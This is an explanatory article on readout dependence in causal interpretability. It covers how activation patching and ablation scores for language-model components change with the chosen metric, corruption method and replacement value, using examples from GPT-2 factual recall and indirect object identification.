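# Readout dependence in causal interpretability: option probability and generated text under ablation

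## How a component's importance is scored

Causal interpretability research tries to establish which parts of a trained neural network are responsible for an output by altering those parts and measuring the result. In a language model, these parts, or components, range from a whole layer to a single direction in the network's internal activity. A researcher changes one component, runs the model on a set of prompts and records how much the output changes. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of components and ranks them, and the highest-ranked become candidates for explaining the behaviour.

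Researchers can measure how far the output moved in several ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it also produces text. A change inside the network can halve the probability of the correct answer without altering the text, or shift that probability by a few hundredths and reverse the answer. The quantity used to score the change is the readout, and the text the model produces is its realised behaviour. "Readout dependence" means that a component ranks near the top under one readout and near the bottom under another. The phrase is a description, not an established term, but the problem is an old one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that papers in the field tended to use different metrics and different ways of disrupting the prompt, and found that varying these choices could change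 which components appeared important.

### From a prompt to a written answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual architecture, the transformer, turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later interpretability work adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

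Attention heads and MLPs add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Each layer has several heads in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds.

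After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step, with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the original token vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is why researchers can talk about a single head's contribution to an answer.

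The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. A difference of zero means that the two tokens are equally likely, and each further unit multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by about 2.7.

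The model's output is still a probability distribution, and a decoding rule has to turn it into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The most common adjustment is temperature, a number T that the software divides all the logits by before the softmax. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again to produce the next one.

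### Patching and ablation

The standard experiment is activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda describe a version with three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is Paris, and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value. If the output moves towards Paris, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

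Researchers usually express the result as recovery, the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose Paris has probability 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the patched run. Patching then recovers 0.38 / 0.88, or 43%, of the lost probability, which would look like a strong finding for a single component. But if Rome has probability 0.55 in the patched run, greedy decoding still outputs Rome, as it did in the corrupted run.

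Any readout can go into the formula. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines it for a generic metric and applies it even to a count of changed answers, with the sign reversed because fewer changes mean better recovery. The result can fall outside the range 0 to 1, since a patch can overshoot the clean run or push the output further from it. It also becomes unstable when the two reference runs hardly differ, because the denominator is close to zero. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models begin a citation, avoids this by analysing only examples in which the clean and corrupted runs had clear and opposite top tokens.

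Patching also has two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising and noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results, though people often treat them as mirror images. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no visible effect because the other still works. The same component can therefore score high in one direction and zero in the other, even with the same readout.

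Ablation removes a component's information without steering the model toward any particular alternative answer. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation with its activation on another, randomly drawn input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros may push the network into states it does not reach on natural text, in which case the damage may result as much from the unusual replacement as from the loss of the component.

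An intervention on one component also changes the components after it. The total effect is the change in the readout when later components can change too. The direct effect is the change that reaches the output without passing through later components. Ordinary patching and ablation measure the total effect, which can be smaller than the direct effect if later components partly compensate for the intervention (self-repair).

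### The readouts, from graded to realised

Common readouts range from those that detect any change in the network's scores to those that detect only changes in the generated text.

- *Logit*: the correct token's score before the softmax. It picks up components that raise many tokens at once, since it has no fixed baseline.
- *Logit difference*: the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. Anything that raises both equally cancels out.
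- *Probability*: the correct token's share after the softmax, either over the whole vocabulary or, as option-restricted probability, after rescaling so that the listed options sum to one.
- *Log-probability*: the logarithm of that share, which registers relative changes and flattens out once the token is nearly certain.
- *Top token*: whether the correct token has the highest score.
- *Flip rate*: the share of prompts on which the intervention changes the answer given.
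- *Judged text*: what a person, a matching rule or another model makes of the complete generated reply.

In the Paris example, the same patch gets very different recovery scores depending on the measure. Suppose Rome has probability 0.02 in the clean run and 0.90 in the corrupted run, the reverse of Paris. Recovery is 43% on the probability of Paris, 46% on the logit difference and 79% on the log-probability of Paris. It is only 13% on the log-probability of Rome, because Rome's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.55, and full recovery would bring it down to 0.02. It is zero on the top token, which is still Rome. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) computes recovery on the logit difference and both log-probabilities, which at least makes such disagreements visible.

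Heimersheim and Nanda argue for graded readouts, and for the logit difference in particular. Components add to the residual stream, so a head that favours Paris over Rome by one logit contributes that one logit whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point, and they note that two extra logits can add one percentage point or forty. For example, the same increase takes a token from 0.2% to about 1.5% in one prompt and from 15% to about 57% in another. Discrete readouts can miss a contribution entirely. Usually many components contribute to an answer and no single one is decisive, so a count of changed answers gives no credit to a component that provides a third of the total effect and full credit to whichever one happens to push the total past the threshold. Probability can also understate the effect of harmful components. If the corrupted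 run already gives Paris a probability of only 0.02, no patch can lower it by more than 0.02, however strongly the component works against the right answer, whereas the logit difference can keep falling.

The logit difference also has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. It rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause that. In the Paris example, a patch that damaged the output until Paris and Rome were equally improbable would bring the logit difference to zero, halfway between the corrupted and clean values, and so score 50% recovery without restoring anything. They advise computing several metrics, checking the individual logits, and trusting the logit difference most where the metrics conflict. They recommend continuous metrics for exploration, when the aim is to find every contributor, but allow that accuracy suits confirmation,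 since whether the model answers correctly is in some sense what people care about.

The choice of readout depends on the question. Researchers who want to know where a model computes an answer have good reason to prefer a graded readout, such as option probability, because a component can contribute to an answer without determining it. To find out what the model will write without the component, they need the generated text or a readout shown to be linked to it.

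Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, report both kinds of number for the same interventions. Their prompts contain a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and they patch activations from a prompt with the opposite answer into three open models. In Gemma-3-12B, patching a group of ten attention heads moved the logit difference 58% of the way to its value in the other prompt and flipped the answer 91% of the time. A reader given only the 58% would infer a partial effect, while one given only the 91% would infer nearly full control. When the two runs have equal and opposite logit differences, the answer flips at exactly 50% recovery, just above the 46% that the Paris patch reached. An average recovery of 58% can therefore be enough to flip nearly every item.

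### Two heads that change places

Recovery on a single prompt can hide or exaggerate a flip. Worse, averaging over many prompts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers whose probabilities sum to 1. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 50 of the questions and 0.52 on the other 50. Greedy decoding gets all 100 right.

Removing head A affects only the confident questions, where the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.65. Removing head B affects only the undecided ones, where that probability falls from 0.52 to 0.46.

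| Readout, averaged over 100 questions | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Fall in log-probability of the correct answer | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Fall in probability of the correct answer | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Greedy answers that flip | 0 | 50 |

Head A is five times as important as head B by mean probability, and nearly ten times as important by logit difference. Yet ablating head A has no effect on the model's greedy answers, while ablating head B eliminates half of the correct ones. Switching from probability to logit difference is the usual remedy for distorted probability scores, but here it widens the gap between the two heads' scores.

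All the rows are correct, but it would be a mistake to use the top three to predict the fourth. Head A supplies a lot of evidence on questions where the model already favors its answer by a wide margin, while head B supplies a little on questions close enough for that to decide the answer. The figures are invented and simplified. In a real model, the starting probabilities vary, most components affect both confident and undecided prompts, and the two kinds of ranking will often agree. How much they differ depends on how many prompts are near a tie and which components affect those prompts, and an average probability shows neither.

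### Where the disagreement comes from

It would be easy to conclude that probabilities and behaviour are simply different things. For one common case they are the same thing. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model samples it at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. On question i the chance of writing the correct token is then, by definition, the probability P_i that the model assigns to it. Averaging over N questions gives

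expected share of correct answers = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_N) / N,

and the right-hand side is the mean probability. An intervention that lowers the mean probability by 0.15 lowers the expected share of correct answers by 0.15, whichever questions it acts on.

With sampling at temperature 1, the two heads are again ranked as they were by mean probability. The intact model gets 73.5 questions right on average, the model without head A 58.5, and the model without head B 70.5. The number correct in any one run of 100 has a standard deviation of nearly four, so the loss from removing head B could easily fail to show up in a single pair of runs. The identity applies to the rate of correct answers but not to the flip rate. Two independent samples from the intact model would disagree on about 30 of the 100 questions without any intervention, so a flip rate under sampling means little until that background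 is subtracted.

The mean probability of an answer can differ from the rate at which the model gives it only if this set-up changes so that the decoding rule imposes a threshold, the probability is rescaled, or the answer is longer than one token.

A decoding threshold explains the two-head example. Greedy decoding uses only which token is most probable, and lowering the temperature from 1 toward 0 approaches this gradually. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), which compares the reliability of models under different decoding settings, uses greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, removing head A would lose about 11 correct answers in 100 and removing head B about 6, so head A still ranks higher. At 0.1, removing head A would lose a tenth of an answer in 100, and removing head B would lose 26. The order reverses somewhere between 0.4 and 0.35, although the network is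 the same. Truncation is another threshold. A patch may multiply a token's probability tenfold and still leave it below the cutoff, so the token can never appear in the text.

Rescaling over the options can be misleading when the listed options hold only a small part of the probability. For example, a model might give the letter A a probability of 0.06, B 0.04, and the word "The" 0.70 on a multiple-choice prompt because it is about to reply in a sentence. Rescaled over the options, A's probability is 0.60. If an intervention swaps the probabilities of the two letters, A's rescaled probability drops to 0.40 and the preferred option changes, but greedy decoding still writes "The". Sampling at temperature 1 produces the letter A in 4% of replies instead of 6%, a change of 2 points, while the rescaled score changes by 20. The letters' probabilities don't determine which option the sentence goes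 on to name. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) pairs a graded score with a check on whether the correct answer has the highest logit, but the check compares only the four options, so a word outside the list could outscore all of them unnoticed.

Thavarasa and Sukumar guard against this by counting a flip only if the two labels together hold at least 0.30 of the full probability. This gate is meant to exclude patches that merely scramble the output. With it in place, patching in a random vector of matched size flipped about 2% of answers. The gate is a sensible minimum, but it is loose. A case can pass with 0.30 on the labels and 0.70 on a single unrelated token, and greedy decoding would then write neither label.

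When an answer has several tokens, many experiments score only the first. If a model splits numbers into digits, 137 and 152 start with the same token, so they get the same first-token score. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that take images as well as text extract values from bar charts, avoids this problem with teacher forcing. The experimenter feeds in the tokens of a given answer one by one, regardless of what the model would have written, and adds up their log-probabilities. The difference between the totals for the original and alternative answers then replaces the logit difference in the recovery formula.

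Under sampling at temperature 1, the probability of a whole token sequence equals the expected rate at which the model writes that exact sequence, so the one-token identity still holds if the researcher scores the full string. It fails if the researcher scores only the first token, or if many different strings would count as the same answer, as in nearly any free-form reply. Greedy decoding follows a single branch, so when a token narrowly loses early on, the model cannot write any of the continuations that begin with it. An effect that looks negligible at one position may also matter over a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives the example of a 3% chance, at each step, of drawing an implausible token. Over 500 tokens at least one such draw is practically certain, and the model conditions everything that follows on it.

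Thavarasa and Sukumar reran their main experiment in Gemma-3-4B with two-token answers such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog", scored by teacher forcing. The patch that reverses the rule's condition flipped 99% of items, which is good evidence that their finding does not depend on one-token labels. A flip still means that one of two prepared answers overtook the other in total log-probability, and they note that they have not tested free-form completions.

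## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL scored by probability and by logit difference

Much of the early work on patching used sentences that stop just before a well-known fact, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers that OpenAI released in 2019, completes this sentence with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations inside the model that produce such answers, scoring each activation by how much it restored the probability of the correct answer. Later researchers repeated the experiment with other scores and got different results.

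### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in the denoising direction, with a corrupted run that needs no second prompt. The researchers add random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of token vectors in general, so the model can still read the rest of the sentence but has lost much of the information about its subject. They then restore the clean activation at one token and one layer. The score, which they call the indirect effect, is

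indirect effect = P(correct answer, with noise and restoration) − P(correct answer, with noise only).

This is the numerator of the recovery formula.

Meng and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly under greedy decoding. The mean probability of the correct token was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The average score was especially high at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer there. It was also especially high at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

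They then tested the MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The noise had removed about 18.6 points, so the MLP window recovered roughly 35% of the loss. They proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

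These averages don't show how often the restored model would write the correct answer. In the clean run, greedy decoding got every fact right with a mean probability of 27.0%, because the remaining probability was spread over many other tokens. With the MLP window restored, the mean was 15.0%. Greedy decoding might still produce most of the answers if each had a probability of 15%, but it would produce only about a seventh of them if one in seven were nearly certain and the rest were near zero.

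### Changing the corruption and the window

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption. One was the Gaussian noise of the original. The other was token replacement, which swaps the subject for a different one of the same length in tokens, so that the corrupted prompt is also an ordinary sentence. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts for this, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used each prompt in a pair both as the clean and as the corrupted one. The correct token had a mean probability of 49.0%. (The main text of their paper calls this figure an accuracy and the appendix calls it a probability, two quantities that have to agree only under sampling at temperature 1.)

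They first patched MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, much as in the original work. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under replacement.

So the corruption method alone can determine whether a middle-layer peak appears. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that never occur on real text, and they recommend token replacement where possible, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, replacement instead gave the stronger peaks, up to four times as strong as those from noise. The amount of noise also matters. When Meng and colleagues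 used a third of their usual noise level, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small for the effects of individual activations to stand out.

### What the ratios compare

Zhang and Nanda next patched the MLPs at every token position, again with a five-layer window, and compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in the middle of it. For each corruption method and each readout they calculated

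ratio = (effects at the last subject token, summed over all layers) / (effects at the middle subject tokens, summed over all layers).

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio of 4.33 means that, by probability, the last subject token had more than four times the total effect of the middle ones. By logit difference, on the same patches, its effect was only 22% larger. Under noise, the last subject token has a larger effect than the middle ones by probability but a smaller one by logit difference. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, so their emphasis on the last subject token is partly due to the readout. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with windows of three and ten layers, and in GPT-J.

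The ratios are a weaker test of the claim about middle layers. They sum over all layers, including the first few, where patching has a large effect in GPT-2 on almost any task. The definition also doesn't specify whether to sum or average over the middle tokens of a long subject, and this choice could change whether a ratio is above or below 1. Neither problem affects the comparison across a row of the table, since both columns use the same patches and tokens.

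The logit difference also measures something slightly different in the two rows. With token replacement, the wrong answer is the answer to the corrupted prompt, such as Kyoto. Noise doesn't imply any particular wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt. Under noise, the readout therefore compares Paris with a city that nothing in the corrupted input specifically favors.

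### Why the softmax distorts the scores

The softmax formula explains how the two readouts can diverge in this way. Let z be the logit of the correct token and let S be the sum of exp(z(w)) over all the other tokens w. If a patch changes only z, then

P = exp(z) / (exp(z) + S), and therefore dP/dz = P(1 − P).

The slope is the rate at which probability changes with the logit. It is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. When P is close to zero, the slope is approximately P, so the curve is nearly flat at a probability of 0.03. The curve also flattens near P = 1, where the slope is approximately 1 − P. This flattening at both ends is called saturation.

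Probability understates harmful components because they push the probability further into the flat part of the curve near zero. The table below shows how much the probability changes when a patch raises or lowers the correct token's logit by 2. Measured by logit difference, every entry would be +2 or −2.

| Probability in the corrupted run | Patch adds 2 logits | Patch removes 2 logits |
|---|---|---|
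| 0.50 | +0.381 | −0.381 |
| 0.13 | +0.395 | −0.110 |
| 0.03 | +0.156 | −0.026 |
| 0.0005 | +0.003 | −0.0004 |

At a starting probability of 0.03, the helpful component scores six times as high as an equally strong harmful one. A researcher who keeps only the largest effects would miss the harmful component.

The lower three starting points come from Zhang and Nanda's experiment on a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the correct name's score. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With token replacement, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03, and the cut-off for a harmful head was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so probability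 failed to detect it, although the logit difference did. With noise, the starting probability was 0.13, and both heads passed the cut-off. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the sentence, the starting probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then failed to detect either head, but the logit difference could still detect them.

The same curve exaggerates helpful effects when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose the corrupted run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02. At one token position, patching a single layer adds three logits. At another, patching any one of three layers adds one logit. Summed over layers, both positions score three logits. By probability, the first scores 0.27 and the second only 0.10, because while the probability is low, each extra logit raises it by more than the one before. This would produce the pattern in the ratios if the last subject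 token had a few strong layers and the middle tokens had many weak ones. Zhang and Nanda don't test that explanation, but it fits Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that probability makes patching plots look too sharp.

Because probability is not linear in the logits, patching a window of layers together can also raise it by more than the sum of the layers' separate effects. For example, three layers that add one logit each raise the probability by 0.27 when patched together, but their separate effects add up to only 0.10. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the input and probability to score the effect. The peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from summing single-layer effects, for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively. Patching single layers showed at most a weak peak.

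Saturation is probably not the whole reason, since joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the settings they tried, including the logit difference. They suggest that patching a block of layers also stops corrupted information from passing through it, and that neighbouring layers may act jointly. In either case, a peak "at layer 16" refers to a group of layers around layer 16. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

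### Exploration, confirmation and a score that jumps

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous readouts for exploration and discrete ones for confirmation because the two kinds of experiment work differently. In exploration, a researcher patches one component at a time. In confirmation, the researcher tests a proposed circuit, a set of components that together perform the task, by patching many components at once. The expected answer is then close to yes or no, and a sound result should show up on every reasonable metric.

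To show how the readouts differ, they run one patching experiment on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL, and plot several readouts against the patched layer. The rank of the correct answer among all tokens jumps around layer 15, as its logit overtakes the last competitors, and doesn't respond to other changes. Probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and is flat after layer 18. The log-probability levels off after layer 17, although the logit difference shows that the model's preference for the answer can still grow.

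A researcher looking for the decisive layer could therefore pick layer 15 or 17 from the same experiment. The jump in rank is the useful part of the plot for predicting what the model will write, because it marks where greedy decoding starts to produce the correct answer. But the jump does not reflect the contributions of earlier layers, which may have done the most to produce that answer. This is one prompt in one model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

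### Does tracing predict where an edit will succeed?

Meng and colleagues also supported their account with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes the second weight matrix of one MLP so that the vector representing a subject produces a new output, chosen to make a false answer probable, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when they targeted the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. They took this as confirmation of their account because the region matched the causal traces.

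That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether its result holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact at layer 6 and another at layer 18, editing layer 6 should work better for the first. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured the tracing effect as the recovery in the true answer's probability, using a five-layer window.

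Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is also a rescaled probability:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression over all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6%, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

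These numbers are hard to interpret because ROME's rewrite scores were near the ceiling, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left very little variation for tracing to predict, and the drop at the last layer probably accounts for much of what the choice of layer explains. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 also look almost identical, although they differ by more than one logit. But the ceiling is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the variations Hase and colleagues ran. With MEMIT, a related method that spreads the edit over several layers, the choice of layer explained only 67.7% of the variance, and tracing added 0.1 points. On rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained 27.9% for ROME, tracing added 2.4 points. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations.

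They then changed the editing task to make it resemble tracing. The variants included erasing the true answer, amplifying it, and forcing the model to give it despite a noisy subject. The last variant, which has the same input and target as causal tracing, gave the strongest link between tracing and editing. When they fine-tuned five layers, tracing added 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, the largest gain in any variant.

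This disagreement differs in kind from the one in Zhang and Nanda's ratios. When the edit erases or amplifies a fact, tracing and editing are both measured by the probability of the same true answer, but their results still don't match. The interventions differ, since tracing restores an activation for one run while editing changes the weights. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which need not be the best place to override it. They suggest that an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute.

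The study also doesn't compare probability with generated text. The additional scores, for rephrased prompts and for similar subjects that the edit should not affect, are again probabilities of the new answer. This matters little for ROME on the edited prompt, because an average rewrite score of 99% means that at most 2% of the facts can score below 0.5. Whenever the score is above 0.5, the new answer has more than half of the probability, so greedy decoding will write it. The same can't be inferred for rephrased prompts or for weaker editing methods. Meng and colleagues did examine generated text by having fifteen volunteers compare passages from models edited with ROME and with a form of fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that had not shown up in the automatic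 scores.

### Later tests of localisation and editing

Later work has mostly supported the separation between locating a fact and editing it, with one exception. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These figures compare layers, as Meng and colleagues did, and not individual facts. The 0.98 correlation is therefore compatible with the finding of Hase and colleagues, since the layer where edits work best on average can also be the layer where tracing effects peak, even if tracing does not predict which facts are exceptions.

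The location can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing stored facts, reports that causal traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all with the answer Paris. Three prompts about one landmark are only anecdotal evidence, but this variation is a practical problem for any method that has to pick a single layer to edit.

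Other studies have examined the side effects of editing, which cannot be detected from a score on the edited prompt. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing methods guided by causal tracing tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts, and proposed selecting individual neurons instead. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited a model's knowledge of a group of athletes. Editing the components selected by causal tracing reduced accuracy on those facts to 0%, but the change did not fully carry over to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Of the selection methods compared, only choosing the components by hand produced a change that fully carried over, and it also did the least damage to the model's other abilities.

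## Name completion in GPT-2 small and the choice of replacement value

Noise and substitute subjects gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Ablation raises a similar problem. A researcher who removes a component must put some value in its place for the network to run, and the measured damage depends on that value. Much of the evidence comes from one small task, in which GPT-2 small, a 12-layer version of the model, completes a sentence with a name.

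### The task and the heads that perform it

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

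Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, reports about 80% accuracy on the task. If accuracy there means that the right name is the top token, then on nearly one prompt in five the model scores the right name above the wrong one but would still write something else. The logit difference misses these cases because it compares only the two names.

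The readouts also respond differently to changes in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned John once more, the mean logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, while Mary's mean probability rose from 0.49 to 0.59. Mary's added probability must have come mainly from tokens other than John. An extra sentence about Mary reduced the logit difference to 1.23, and John's logit then exceeded Mary's on 23.4% of prompts.

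GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of them, which work roughly in this order:

- *Duplicate Token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that a name has occurred twice, and where.
- *S-Inhibition heads* carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the next group of heads away from John.
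- *Name Mover heads* attend to the names from the last token and copy the one they attend to, normally Mary, into the output.

Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. These are the harmful heads that Zhang and Nanda used to compare probability with the logit difference. The remaining heads either help detect the repetition or are backups that copy the name when the Name Movers are missing.

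To test this circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads and measured the logit difference again. It changed by 0.46, so the circuit alone retained 87% of the full model's score. That percentage applies to one replacement value, which they chose after another gave noisy results.

### What a replacement takes out and puts in

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

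output on prompt x = average output + deviation on prompt x

Mean ablation removes only an activation's deviation from its average, while zero ablation removes the average as well. Later layers have adjusted to that average during training, much as they would to a fixed bias term, so they may depend on it even though it contains no information about the particular prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why their zero ablation results were noisy, and they used mean ablation instead.

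The choice of prompts used to compute the mean determines which information the ablation removes. Every prompt in the name task repeats one name, so a Duplicate Token head's average output over these prompts still signals a repetition. Replacing the head's output with that average leaves much of its contribution in place. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each template, so that the replacement kept the grammatical information for its position.

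In resample ablation, the replacement activation carries information about the names and wording of the prompt it came from. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the name task with one in which GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The year prompts share one template, so a randomly drawn prompt differs only in its subject and years, and resampling does relatively little damage. In the name task, a prompt from another template can differ at almost every token. Resampling then puts an activation from the middle of one sentence into an unrelated position in another, which does much more damage.

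Counterfactual ablation avoids most of this by pairing each prompt with one that differs only in the relevant details, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. But many kinds of text have no suitable counterpart. Li and Janson give the example of adding "not" to a sentence, which shifts every later token by one position. The paired prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value still carries information about the original.

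Li and Janson describe the problem as two effects that the usual scores combine. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the introduction of false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it into a state that it never reached in training. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer with certainty and the loss is infinite, so this loss doesn't measure what the classifier can do without the component.

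Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of D(P, Q_a)

P is the intact model's distribution over the next token, Q_a is the distribution when the component has the value a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens v of P(v) · log(P(v) / Q_a(v)). D is zero when the two distributions are identical. Li and Janson start with a at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

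No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on this measure than the optimal constant. The damage done by a random replacement is the average over the constants it might draw, so it cannot be less than the damage done by the best of them. Li and Janson infer that any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation is spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than those replacements do.

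| Replacement | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The average output and the deviation | A value outside the component's normal range |
| Mean | Whatever varies within the reference prompts | A blend that no single prompt produces |
| Resample | The original prompt's information | Details of an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | The difference between two matched prompts | The partner prompt's details |
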